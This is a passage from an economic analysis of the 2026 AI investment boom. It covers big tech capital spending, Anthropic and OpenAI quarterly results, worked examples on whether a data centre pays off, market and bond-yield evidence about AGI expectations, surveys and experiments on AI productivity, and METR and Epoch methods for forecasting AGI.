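| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |

Amazon's total includes its shopping business, and its cloud arm accounted for $51.1 billion. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. It still expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

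Until recently, these companies could pay for this spending with cash from their older businesses. In the year to June 2026, Amazon's operations generated $161.4 billion in cash, $7.6 billion less than its capital expenditure. Three months later, the shortfall was more than five times as large. The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion within a year, and only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter.

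The rest has to come from savings, borrowing, or contracts under which someone else owns the building. Meta, for example, will fund a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and rent them starting in 2028 and 2029. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases that have not begun and other obligations. Capital expenditure for 2026 therefore understates what companies have already agreed to pay.

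Some of the risk may pass to lenders. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, describes a debt deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A company set up for the purpose would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom would partly guarantee the chips' future value. At that point, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

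### What the developers earn and lose

Anthropic reported its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an update to its prospectus. Rijo (2026) quotes the amendment at length in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI does not publish accounts, but reporters have seen figures it gave investors, and Dina (2026) collects them in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

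| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's adjusted margin also leaves out stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Even so, by its own adjusted figures, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in.

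Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its longer contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the donation scheme.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, about forty times its operating loss. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic had sold these notes to raise money, and the charge grew because investors thought the company was worth more. For example, if a lender pays $1 billion for a note and the shares it can claim rise in value to $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss, although no cash has left the company. Over nine months, the charge made up $94 billion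 of a $104 billion net loss, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure over roughly two decades, including $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business. The total equals about 13 years of sales at the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, which Anthropic can pay because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before it sold shares to the public. Its ability to make later payments depends on growth, which has slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter.

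### One data centre, three rationales

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to build a $100 billion data centre. The figures below are assumptions unless sourced, and are meant to show which assumptions matter.

#### Deployment

About 65 percent of Google's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres with expected lives of seven to 40 years. On that pattern, $65 billion buys chips and other equipment that last six years, and $35 billion buys buildings, power and cooling that last, say, 20. Let running costs be $5 billion a year and the return that investors require be 10 percent. The yearly payment that recovers a sum $K$ over $n$ years with a return of $r$ is

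$$K \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}.$$

This is $14.9 billion for the equipment and $4.1 billion for the buildings. With running costs included, the data centre has to bring in about $24 billion a year from the day it opens.

| Assumptions | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| Equipment lasts six years, 10% return | $24 billion |
| Equipment lasts six years, 15% return | $28 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years, 10% return | $35 billion |
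| Six years, 10% return, but income from the equipment falls 20% a year | $32 billion in the first year |

The lifetime of the equipment makes the largest difference. A six-year-old chip may still work well but earn very little, because customers can rent a newer one that does the same job for less.

The revenue in the table is rent paid to the data centre's owner. An AI developer that rented the whole building would also have to pay researchers. If the developer spent half of its income on computing, it would need about $48 billion a year from customers, roughly 70 percent of Anthropic's current revenue.

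#### AGI

If ordinary customers pay only enough to cover running costs, recovering the $100 billion depends on AGI. If AGI would bring profits with a present value of $10 trillion, the earlier condition $p \times s \times V > C$ requires the probability of AGI to exceed $100 billion divided by the investor's share of the $10 trillion.

| Share of the payoff that the investor keeps | Probability of AGI needed |
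|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |

A later payoff makes the bet worse. If the $10 trillion is undiscounted and arrives in five years, a 10 percent required return reduces its present value to $6.2 trillion. An investor who keeps 2 percent of that needs about an 81 percent chance of the payoff to justify the bet.

If chips last six years, someone who expects AGI in ten has good reason to secure land and electricity now, but hardly any reason to buy chips for that purpose. Buying chips today for the sake of AGI makes sense only if the buyer expects AGI soon or believes this year's chips will help produce the research that leads to it.

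Ordinary revenue can cover much of the cost. If customers would repay $80 billion of the $100 billion, the prospect of AGI has to justify only the other $20 billion, and the investor who keeps 2 percent of the $10 trillion needs a 10 percent chance of AGI to break even on average. A believer in AGI and a sceptic might then disagree only about whether that last fifth of the spending is worthwhile.

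#### Rivalry

This example still assumes that customers would repay $80 billion, but it leaves out AGI profits. It also assumes that a lasting lead over China is worth $20 trillion to the United States, and that this data centre raises the chance of keeping that lead by one percentage point. The expected national benefit is then $200 billion, twice the cost of the data centre.

If a lead prevents China from coercing the United States, every American benefits, including those who put no money into data centres. The investor receives very little of that benefit because it cannot charge the others for theirs. Even if defence contracts bring in another $5 billion of profit, the investor is still $15 billion short and should refuse, although the country would gain from the project. A government that accepted these numbers could pay the missing $15 billion. The rationale therefore supports public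 funding far better than it supports a promise of private profit, unless that profit comes from public funding.

The government gets nothing for its $15 billion if the company would have built the data centre anyway, which is a real possibility when four companies are spending over $700 billion a year without waiting for a subsidy. The extra percentage point may also disappear if China responds by building its own data centre. The assumed value of the lead is so large that an improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point would justify the subsidy, so anyone using this argument needs evidence that the project improves the lead at all.

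### What share prices can reveal

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, discounted for delay and risk. An AI company's share price combines investors' estimates of how likely AGI is, how much it would be worth, how much of that value the company would keep, and what the company may earn without AGI.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It priced the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

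One buyer at that price might assign no value to AGI and expect yearly profit to reach $70 billion soon, valued at 25 times earnings. Another might expect no profit from ordinary business but see a 10 percent chance of a $17.5 trillion payoff from AGI. The same price is consistent with either view. The price also fell 13 percent between the opening and the close, which is not good evidence that AGI became 13 percent less likely that day.

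Price changes after surprising news can be more informative, because they show which way investors revised their expectations. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors were reacting to R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that performed nearly as well as the best American models and seemed to have been cheap to build.

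The fall is hard to explain if investors were thinking mainly about AGI, since cheap and capable models should bring AGI nearer. The rivalry rationale also explains it poorly, since Chinese progress is supposed to be a reason for Americans to buy more chips. The fall makes more sense if investors lowered their forecasts of chip sales, or of the share of AI's value that American companies would keep.

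The timing also counts against the view that prices quickly reflect all public knowledge. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and in December it had published the low training cost of an underlying model. Demand for chips did not shrink afterwards. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the four large American companies' capital expenditure was 84 percent of their total for all of 2024.

Investors who expected the calls of September 2026 to bring a lasting slowdown in AI development should have sold shares, because a slowdown would postpone revenue and reduce orders for chips. On 25 September, however, the Dow Jones index rose by almost 500 points, led by Microsoft, and Yicai described the AI trade as back. Its headline also mentioned a fall in the price of oil and hopes that the Strait of Hormuz would reopen. Either could have lifted shares, and a single day's rise is not enough to separate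 the causes.

Between July and October, the four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 barely changed. In November, when American share indexes were at seven-month lows, investors paid a record sum for shares in Anthropic, whose chief executive was among those calling for restraint. These investors evidently did not expect a slowdown to ruin the company. They may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, or thought that Anthropic could benefit from one.

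### Whether interest rates reflect an expectation of AGI

Interest rates also give evidence of whether investors expect AGI, regardless of which company builds it. People who expect AGI to make them far richer or kill them within 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued on this basis that investors at that time saw little chance of AGI within 20 years, since interest rates would otherwise have been high.

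*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) calculates how high interest rates might go. In its model, the economy grows 30 percent a year once transformative AI arrives, and interest rates then settle at about 35 percent. Rates also rise beforehand because households compete for wealth, since the amount they hold when the AI arrives determines how much automated labour they will control. This competition pushes the one-year rate to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it. The American bond market has shown no such rise.

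That is good evidence against a general expectation of explosive growth within a few years. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate probability. Suppose that AGI, if it comes before a 30-year bond matures, makes the repayment almost worthless to the lender, because everyone is either very rich or dead. The lender then values the bond only for the futures without AGI. If $p$ is the probability of AGI in that period and $r_0$ the yearly interest rate that the lender would want without it, the rate becomes approximately

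$$r_0 - \frac{\ln(1-p)}{30}.$$

| Probability of AGI within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

To detect a 25 percent chance, an economist would need to know to within one percentage point what long-term rates would be if nobody expected AGI. Government deficits, inflation and central banks make that very hard. The formula also assumes that lenders share in the new wealth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down.

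Researchers can avoid part of this problem by looking at short periods around the release of new models. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi did this in a 2025 study of releases in 2023 and 2024, mostly of closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Yields on long-term American bonds, the returns that buyers receive at current prices, fell around the releases. Yields should have risen if each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth was closer.

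Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, whose weights anyone can download. Long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, with similar patterns in government, corporate and inflation-protected bonds. Since yields had fallen in the earlier study's mostly closed sample, open releases seem to push them up. Björkegren concludes that investors may expect open and closed models to have different economic effects, and that AI releases may affect yields less overall than the earlier study suggested.

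This may be because open models spread cheaply and raise growth more widely, but the yields do not establish that. Both studies also measure how yields react to surprises. Investors who already expected AGI by 2030 would lower their forecasts after a disappointing release, and yields would fall even if they still expected AGI. The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that bond buyers as a group are preparing for AGI soon, and it cannot show how likely they think AGI is.

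### Bubble or shortage

A bubble is a period when people pay far more for assets than the assets are likely to earn. Those who see one in AI can point to the vanishing free cash flow and to OpenAI's losses, which grew even as its revenue rose by half. OpenAI's reported annualised revenue in October was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Competition is also pushing prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

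The companies are also uncomfortably dependent on one another. Amazon's profit of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion before tax from investments, mainly its stake in Anthropic. Cloud companies that invest in AI developers also rent computing power to them. If Anthropic did badly, a cloud company that had invested in it would lose both revenue and some of the value of its stake.

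But there is a great deal of evidence that customers want more computing power than they can get. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that revenue at Azure, its cloud business, rose 48 percent in a year and that its commercial customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue. In January 2026, Microsoft said that about 45 percent of such contracts were with OpenAI, so part of that demand depends on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money. Anthropic reports that its existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

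Some of this demand exists because developers sell below cost. That explanation fits OpenAI, which has cut prices aggressively, but it fits Anthropic less well. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic's revenue covers its operating costs, which include $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

Microsoft's Azure had revenue of $33.2 billion in the third quarter, an annualized increase of about $43 billion from a year earlier. At the rate in the example above, $24 billion of annual revenue per $100 billion invested, Microsoft's planned capital expenditure of $170 billion for 2026 would need about $41 billion a year. By this rough comparison, Azure is growing at about the pace that the spending requires. But the current growth comes largely from capacity that Microsoft built earlier, when it was spending less. Azure has to add a similar amount again for the 2026 investment,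 and more for 2027.

Both sides could be right, because computing power is scarce now and any bubble would be in prices that depend on the future. Anthropic pays much more for computing power at short notice than under multi-year contracts. Long contracts usually bring a discount, but a gap this large also suggests that suppliers expect computing power to be less scarce later. By then, the capacity that Google, Anthropic and others have promised to pay for will be arriving, and companies will have to find customers for it at whatever price the market offers. The present shortage makes fraud or mass delusion a poor description of the boom, but companies could still build too much.

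### Why spending does not identify the belief behind it

Companies buy the same chips whether they expect AGI in 2028 or only strong demand for cloud services. A company that expects neither may also buy them, for fear of losing customers to a competitor with more capacity. The motives also combine easily, as in the data-centre example, where an investor may rely on ordinary revenue to cover most of the cost and on AGI or a subsidy to cover the rest.

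Details of the spending are slightly better evidence, though most can be read in more than one way. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes on short-lived assets such as processors, compared with half of it a year earlier. 财联社 interprets this as a preference for equipment that produces revenue quickly, which suits the deployment rationale, but a company in a hurry to reach AGI would also buy processors first. Fitzgerald counts how often companies mention superintelligence when they present their results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. This shows what the two companies thought would persuade shareholders, but their executives may hold other views in private.

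Debt is better evidence of lenders' motives than of borrowers'. A lender who helps to pay for a data centre earns only the agreed interest, even if AGI makes the borrower immensely rich. The AGI rationale therefore gives lenders little reason to lend, unless they also hold shares. Lenders need confidence that customers will pay, that the equipment will keep its value or that a wealthy company will cover the loss. As borrowing pays for more of the boom, more of the investment depends on the deployment rationale, whatever the borrowers believe.

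Spending shows what a borrower believes only when combined with other evidence. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That warning makes its $895 billion of commitments look more like a bet on recursive self-improvement, although a company whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year might have signed many of the same contracts without expecting it. Better evidence would be choices that lose a company money if one rationale is right but not if another is, such as moving scarce chips from paying customers to research that will earn nothing unless AGI arrives.

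## Measurements of AI use and productivity

The deployment rationale for buying chips works only if the people who use AI produce more. Published evidence on this often mixes up access, regular use, time saved on a task, and output. If a hospital buys an AI licence for every doctor, the doctors have access. If a third of them open the program every week, the hospital has regular use. If the program halves the time they need to write a discharge letter, it saves time on a task. The hospital's output rises only if it then treats more patients, or treats them better, with the same staff.

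### How many businesses and workers use AI

According to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25.0 percent of American businesses use AI and 28.2 percent expect to within six months. The Bureau asks whether a business used AI "in any business function" in the past two weeks (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Before November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which would leave out a bakery that used a chatbot only to draft emails.

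The new wording sharply raised the reported rate of AI use. Figures in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, imply that just under 10 percent of firms used AI in September 2025 under the old question. Under the new one, the rate was 18 percent at the end of the year. In manufacturing, the reported rate more than doubled. The jump in a chart that joins the two series is therefore mostly due to the change in wording. The later rise to 19.8 percent in early May 2026 is real, though, because the Bureau used the same wording.

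Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of regularly updated results, covers American employees. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the annual survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI.

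| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Latest figure, late 2026 | Businesses | Any business function, past two weeks | 25% |
| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | 1,032 executives, weighted by their firms' staff | Any of seven technologies, including robotics | 78% |
| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | The same executives | Text generation with language models | 54% |
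| Real-Time Population Survey | May 2026 | Employed adults | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | AI at work every day | 16% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Almost 90% |

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. If nine firms have five employees each, a tenth has 500, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use AI but 92 percent of workers are employed by a firm that does. Employment is also concentrated in the United States, where fewer than 1 percent of firms have 250 or more employees but those firms employ 56 percent of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms use AI when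 each firm counts once and 32 percent when larger firms count for more.

Sampling error explains much less. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that one Gallup wave surveyed 23,717 employees, enough to reduce the random error to about a percentage point. Gallup draws its panel at random, but about 44 percent of the McKinsey respondents who described their own use of AI were top executives. The figure of almost 90 percent in the table is therefore weak evidence about ordinary firms.

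Access to AI is also more common than regular use. In August 2026, 49 percent of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, but only 32 percent said they used it at least a few times a week. (Later on the same page, Gallup describes the first figure as a share of organisations rather than employees.) According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer business functions.

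### How much time workers think they save

Nordqvist reports that American workers used generative AI for 6.3 percent of all working hours in May 2026 and that it saved an estimated 2.2 percent of hours. For the 45 percent of workers who use it, the saving averages about two hours in a 40-hour week. These figures imply that the work done with AI would otherwise have taken about 8.5 percent of all hours, so the tools cut the time for that work by roughly a quarter.

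If workers put all the saved time into equally valuable work, output per hour would be about 2.2 percent higher than without generative AI. With the labour share of 55 percent used in the task-counting estimates, total factor productivity would be about 1.2 percent higher. That would already exceed Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7 percent for a whole decade and be close to Arnon's 1.3 percent.

But workers estimate their own time savings, and they may spend some of the saved time on longer breaks or on polishing memos that were already good enough. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

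Gallup also emphasises that, in organisations that have adopted AI, 65 percent of employees say it has helped their productivity but only 14 percent strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. This comparison is unfair because the 65 percent includes mildly positive answers and the 14 percent only the strongest ones. The gap is much smaller when only the strongest answers are compared, since 17 percent call the effect on their productivity "extremely positive".

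Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem either. American employees who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already, according to *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), another Gallup article. They might be more productive than non-users even without AI.

### Experiments with software developers

Researchers can avoid that problem by deciding at random who may use AI, or for which tasks. Many of the best-known experiments involve programmers, whose work leaves detailed records and who took up AI early. The results may not apply to nurses or sales staff.

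In an early experiment on one small, self-contained task, building a web server, developers with an AI assistant took about 56 percent less time, so their output per hour more than doubled. Gains were smaller in three field experiments that Cui and colleagues ran with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American firm. Access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, raised completed tasks there by 26 percent. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes both studies. The standard error of the 26 percent was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly lie between 6 and 46 percent. Junior developers gained most, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

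In early 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI made experienced software developers faster. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

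Models improved quickly, and METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Experiment | Developers | Effect of AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot field experiments | 4,867 | 26% more tasks completed | 6% to 46% more |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
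| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later ranges include zero, so on their own they do not establish a speed-up. They probably also understate the effect, because some of the most enthusiastic AI users would not take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

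The 2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence about today's tools, although commentators still cite it that way. It is much stronger evidence about how well people judge their own productivity. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents said that AI made them three times as fast, but their median answers put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, they estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, when METR's own trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial covered sixteen different people and measured speed rather than value, but the comparison still casts some doubt on the survey answers. METR's staff, who knew that the developers in the trial had misjudged their own speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

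### What payroll and administrative records add

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, which do not depend on workers' opinions of their own speed. The workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Their earnings and recorded hours did not change, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects above 1 percent. Employers could still have gained, because the records do not measure what each worker produced. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents (programs that carry out many steps of a task alone) were common.

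Young Americans may have fared worse. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The lab's 2025 study of the same question, based on records from the payroll company ADP, found a relative decline of 13 percent.

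If firms produce as much as before with fewer junior staff, their productivity has risen, though people looking for work have fewer openings. But firms may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. Managers have overestimated AI's effect on staffing before. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later 14 percent reported that it had, according to Tinkoff and colleagues.

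### Why large task gains become small company gains

In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 80 percent of respondents say that AI has improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent say that it has contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. The 37 percent figure has not changed in a year, although more organisations now use AI on a large scale. It is a share of respondents, not of companies, and is based on their impressions.

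Part of the gap arises because writing code is only part of making software. Dubach (2026), a blogger on technology and finance, puts its share of the work at 25 to 35 percent. If AI doubled the speed of writing code and changed nothing else, developers would produce only 14 to 21 percent more.

| What happens | Hours saved per 100 |
|---|---|
| Developers spend 30 hours in 100 writing code, and AI halves that | 15 |
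| Checking the AI's code takes 8 extra hours | 7 |
| Only six in ten developers use the tool | 4.2 |
| Developers work a tenth of the company's hours | 0.4 |

A finance director would have trouble finding 0.4 percent in the accounts, even though the programmers' enthusiasm is perfectly justified.

AI-generated code takes work to check. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individuals were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Lines of code are therefore a bad measure of output, though the data don't show that the extra reviewing and errors outweigh the gains, because a large percentage increase in something rare can be small in absolute terms. Google says that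 AI generates 75 percent of its new code, which its engineers then approve, but their approval may not have become faster.

Reorganisation matters too. If a lawyer drafts a contract in an hour instead of a day but the client's committee still meets on Thursdays, the client gets the contract no sooner. Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of profit and call its value significant. Almost three quarters of them say their organisation has fundamentally redesigned its work, compared with a quarter of other respondents. The sample includes only 92 high performers, and well-managed companies may be better at both redesign and profit. McKinsey also sells advice on redesign. Still, the finding fits the history of electric motors in factories.

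Running AI also costs money, and a fifth of respondents say this has limited their organisation's use of it. Profit doesn't capture everything a company achieves with AI, either. If all the firms in an industry become more efficient and compete on price, customers get the gain and profits stay the same. The flat 37 percent is therefore much weaker evidence about productivity than about profit.

### What the national statistics can detect

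Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. In the US nonfarm business sector, it rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly rates are volatile, and the increase over a full year was 2.4 percent. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

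Supporters of the deployment rationale can fairly point to the improvement on the 2010s, but the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT, and the average does not show when or why growth picked up. Data centre construction counts as output immediately, whether or not the centres are ever needed. Lichtenberg notes that AI hardware investment is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, about 2.1 percent of the economy. Some output growth therefore comes from building AI rather than using it.

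The statistics are also too imprecise to test the modest forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the annual increase in productivity at 2.1 percent, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and raised it to 2.4 percent with later data. That revision of 0.3 percentage points exceeds the largest yearly boost Arnon expects from AI, about 0.2 points. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau had raised its estimate for the current cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, largely because people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought.

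Larger effects would be easier to see. Anthropic's original estimate of an extra 1.8 percentage points a year would raise productivity growth to about 4 percent if it otherwise stayed at its long-run average. Growth has exceeded that level in one quarter, but the yearly figure is well below it.

### Whether a dip comes before the gains

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer an explanation for slow results, which they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major technology has to retrain staff and redesign its work, and statisticians count the hours this takes but do not count the new know-how as output. Measured productivity falls at first and rises later, tracing a J.

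Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and produce 100 units. In the next period, they spend five of their 100 hours learning to work with AI, and output falls to 95. After the training, each hour produces 10 percent more than before, and output rises to 110. A statistician who looked only at the training period would report a 5 percent loss, even though the firm had made a good investment.

There is some evidence that the benefits of AI take time to appear. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) used Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. It found that adopting AI lowered productivity by about 1.3 percentage points at first, but early adopters later grew faster. These results may not apply to chatbots, because the data predate generative AI and factory systems for predicting machine faults need far more installation.

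The evidence for a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises, is weaker for current AI. METR's ten returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up, which fits a J-curve, but their tools improved in the meantime and the margins of error are wide. National productivity shows no obvious dip. The dip also requires firms to be paying for reorganisation, and most McKinsey respondents outside the high performers report no fundamental redesign. The J-curve gives a company that bought licences and changed nothing else no reason to expect a later rise in productivity.

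Researchers could test whether AI's productivity gains are delayed or simply small by following the same firms for several years. If reorganisation takes two years to raise productivity, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should now be more productive than similar firms that adopted it in 2025, and those that spent most on retraining should have had the largest initial falls in productivity and the largest recoveries. If AI does little for most companies, the extra two years should make no difference. Comparing both groups in the same year would largely remove the effect of better models, since both could buy the same ones.

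Measuring AI's effect on productivity requires records of each firm's output, hours and spending on training. It also requires adoption dates that do not simply reflect good management. A retailer that gave AI to randomly chosen branches first would provide ideal data. The Census Bureau has begun asking about training and changes to workflows. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms which use AI more broadly perform better commercially, but causation could run either way, because successful firms can afford more AI. A paper by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, so asking managers what they hope to gain is a poor substitute for tracking results.

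Explaining weak results by delay also requires estimating how long the delay will last. Electric motors took decades to transform factories, but Google expects its servers to last six years. Productivity gains that arrived in 2040 would confirm the economic forecast, but they would come too late to repay investors for the chips they are buying now.

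## Forecasts of AGI and surveys of opinion

How much of the present spending the AGI rationale can support depends on when AGI will arrive, because a server bought today can help to build AGI in 2030 but not in 2050. Forecasters estimate the date by extending trends, modelling how AI will speed up its own development, or asking experts.

### Extending a trend

METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds four times in five. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes. If $H$ is the present horizon, $T$ the target and $D$ the time the horizon takes to double, then

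$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2(T/H).$$

Starting from Mythos, some assumed doubling times give these dates.

| Target task | Doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | Late 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 | Late 2035 |

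The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows which row corresponds to AGI. A model that can do a year of programming may still be unable to run a hospital's accounts department, and the trend may change before it reaches that level.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how this research organisation, which tracks AI progress, combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. A model gets more credit for doing well on hard tests, and a test counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark, which in its simplest form is

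$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is now the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never run on the same benchmark.

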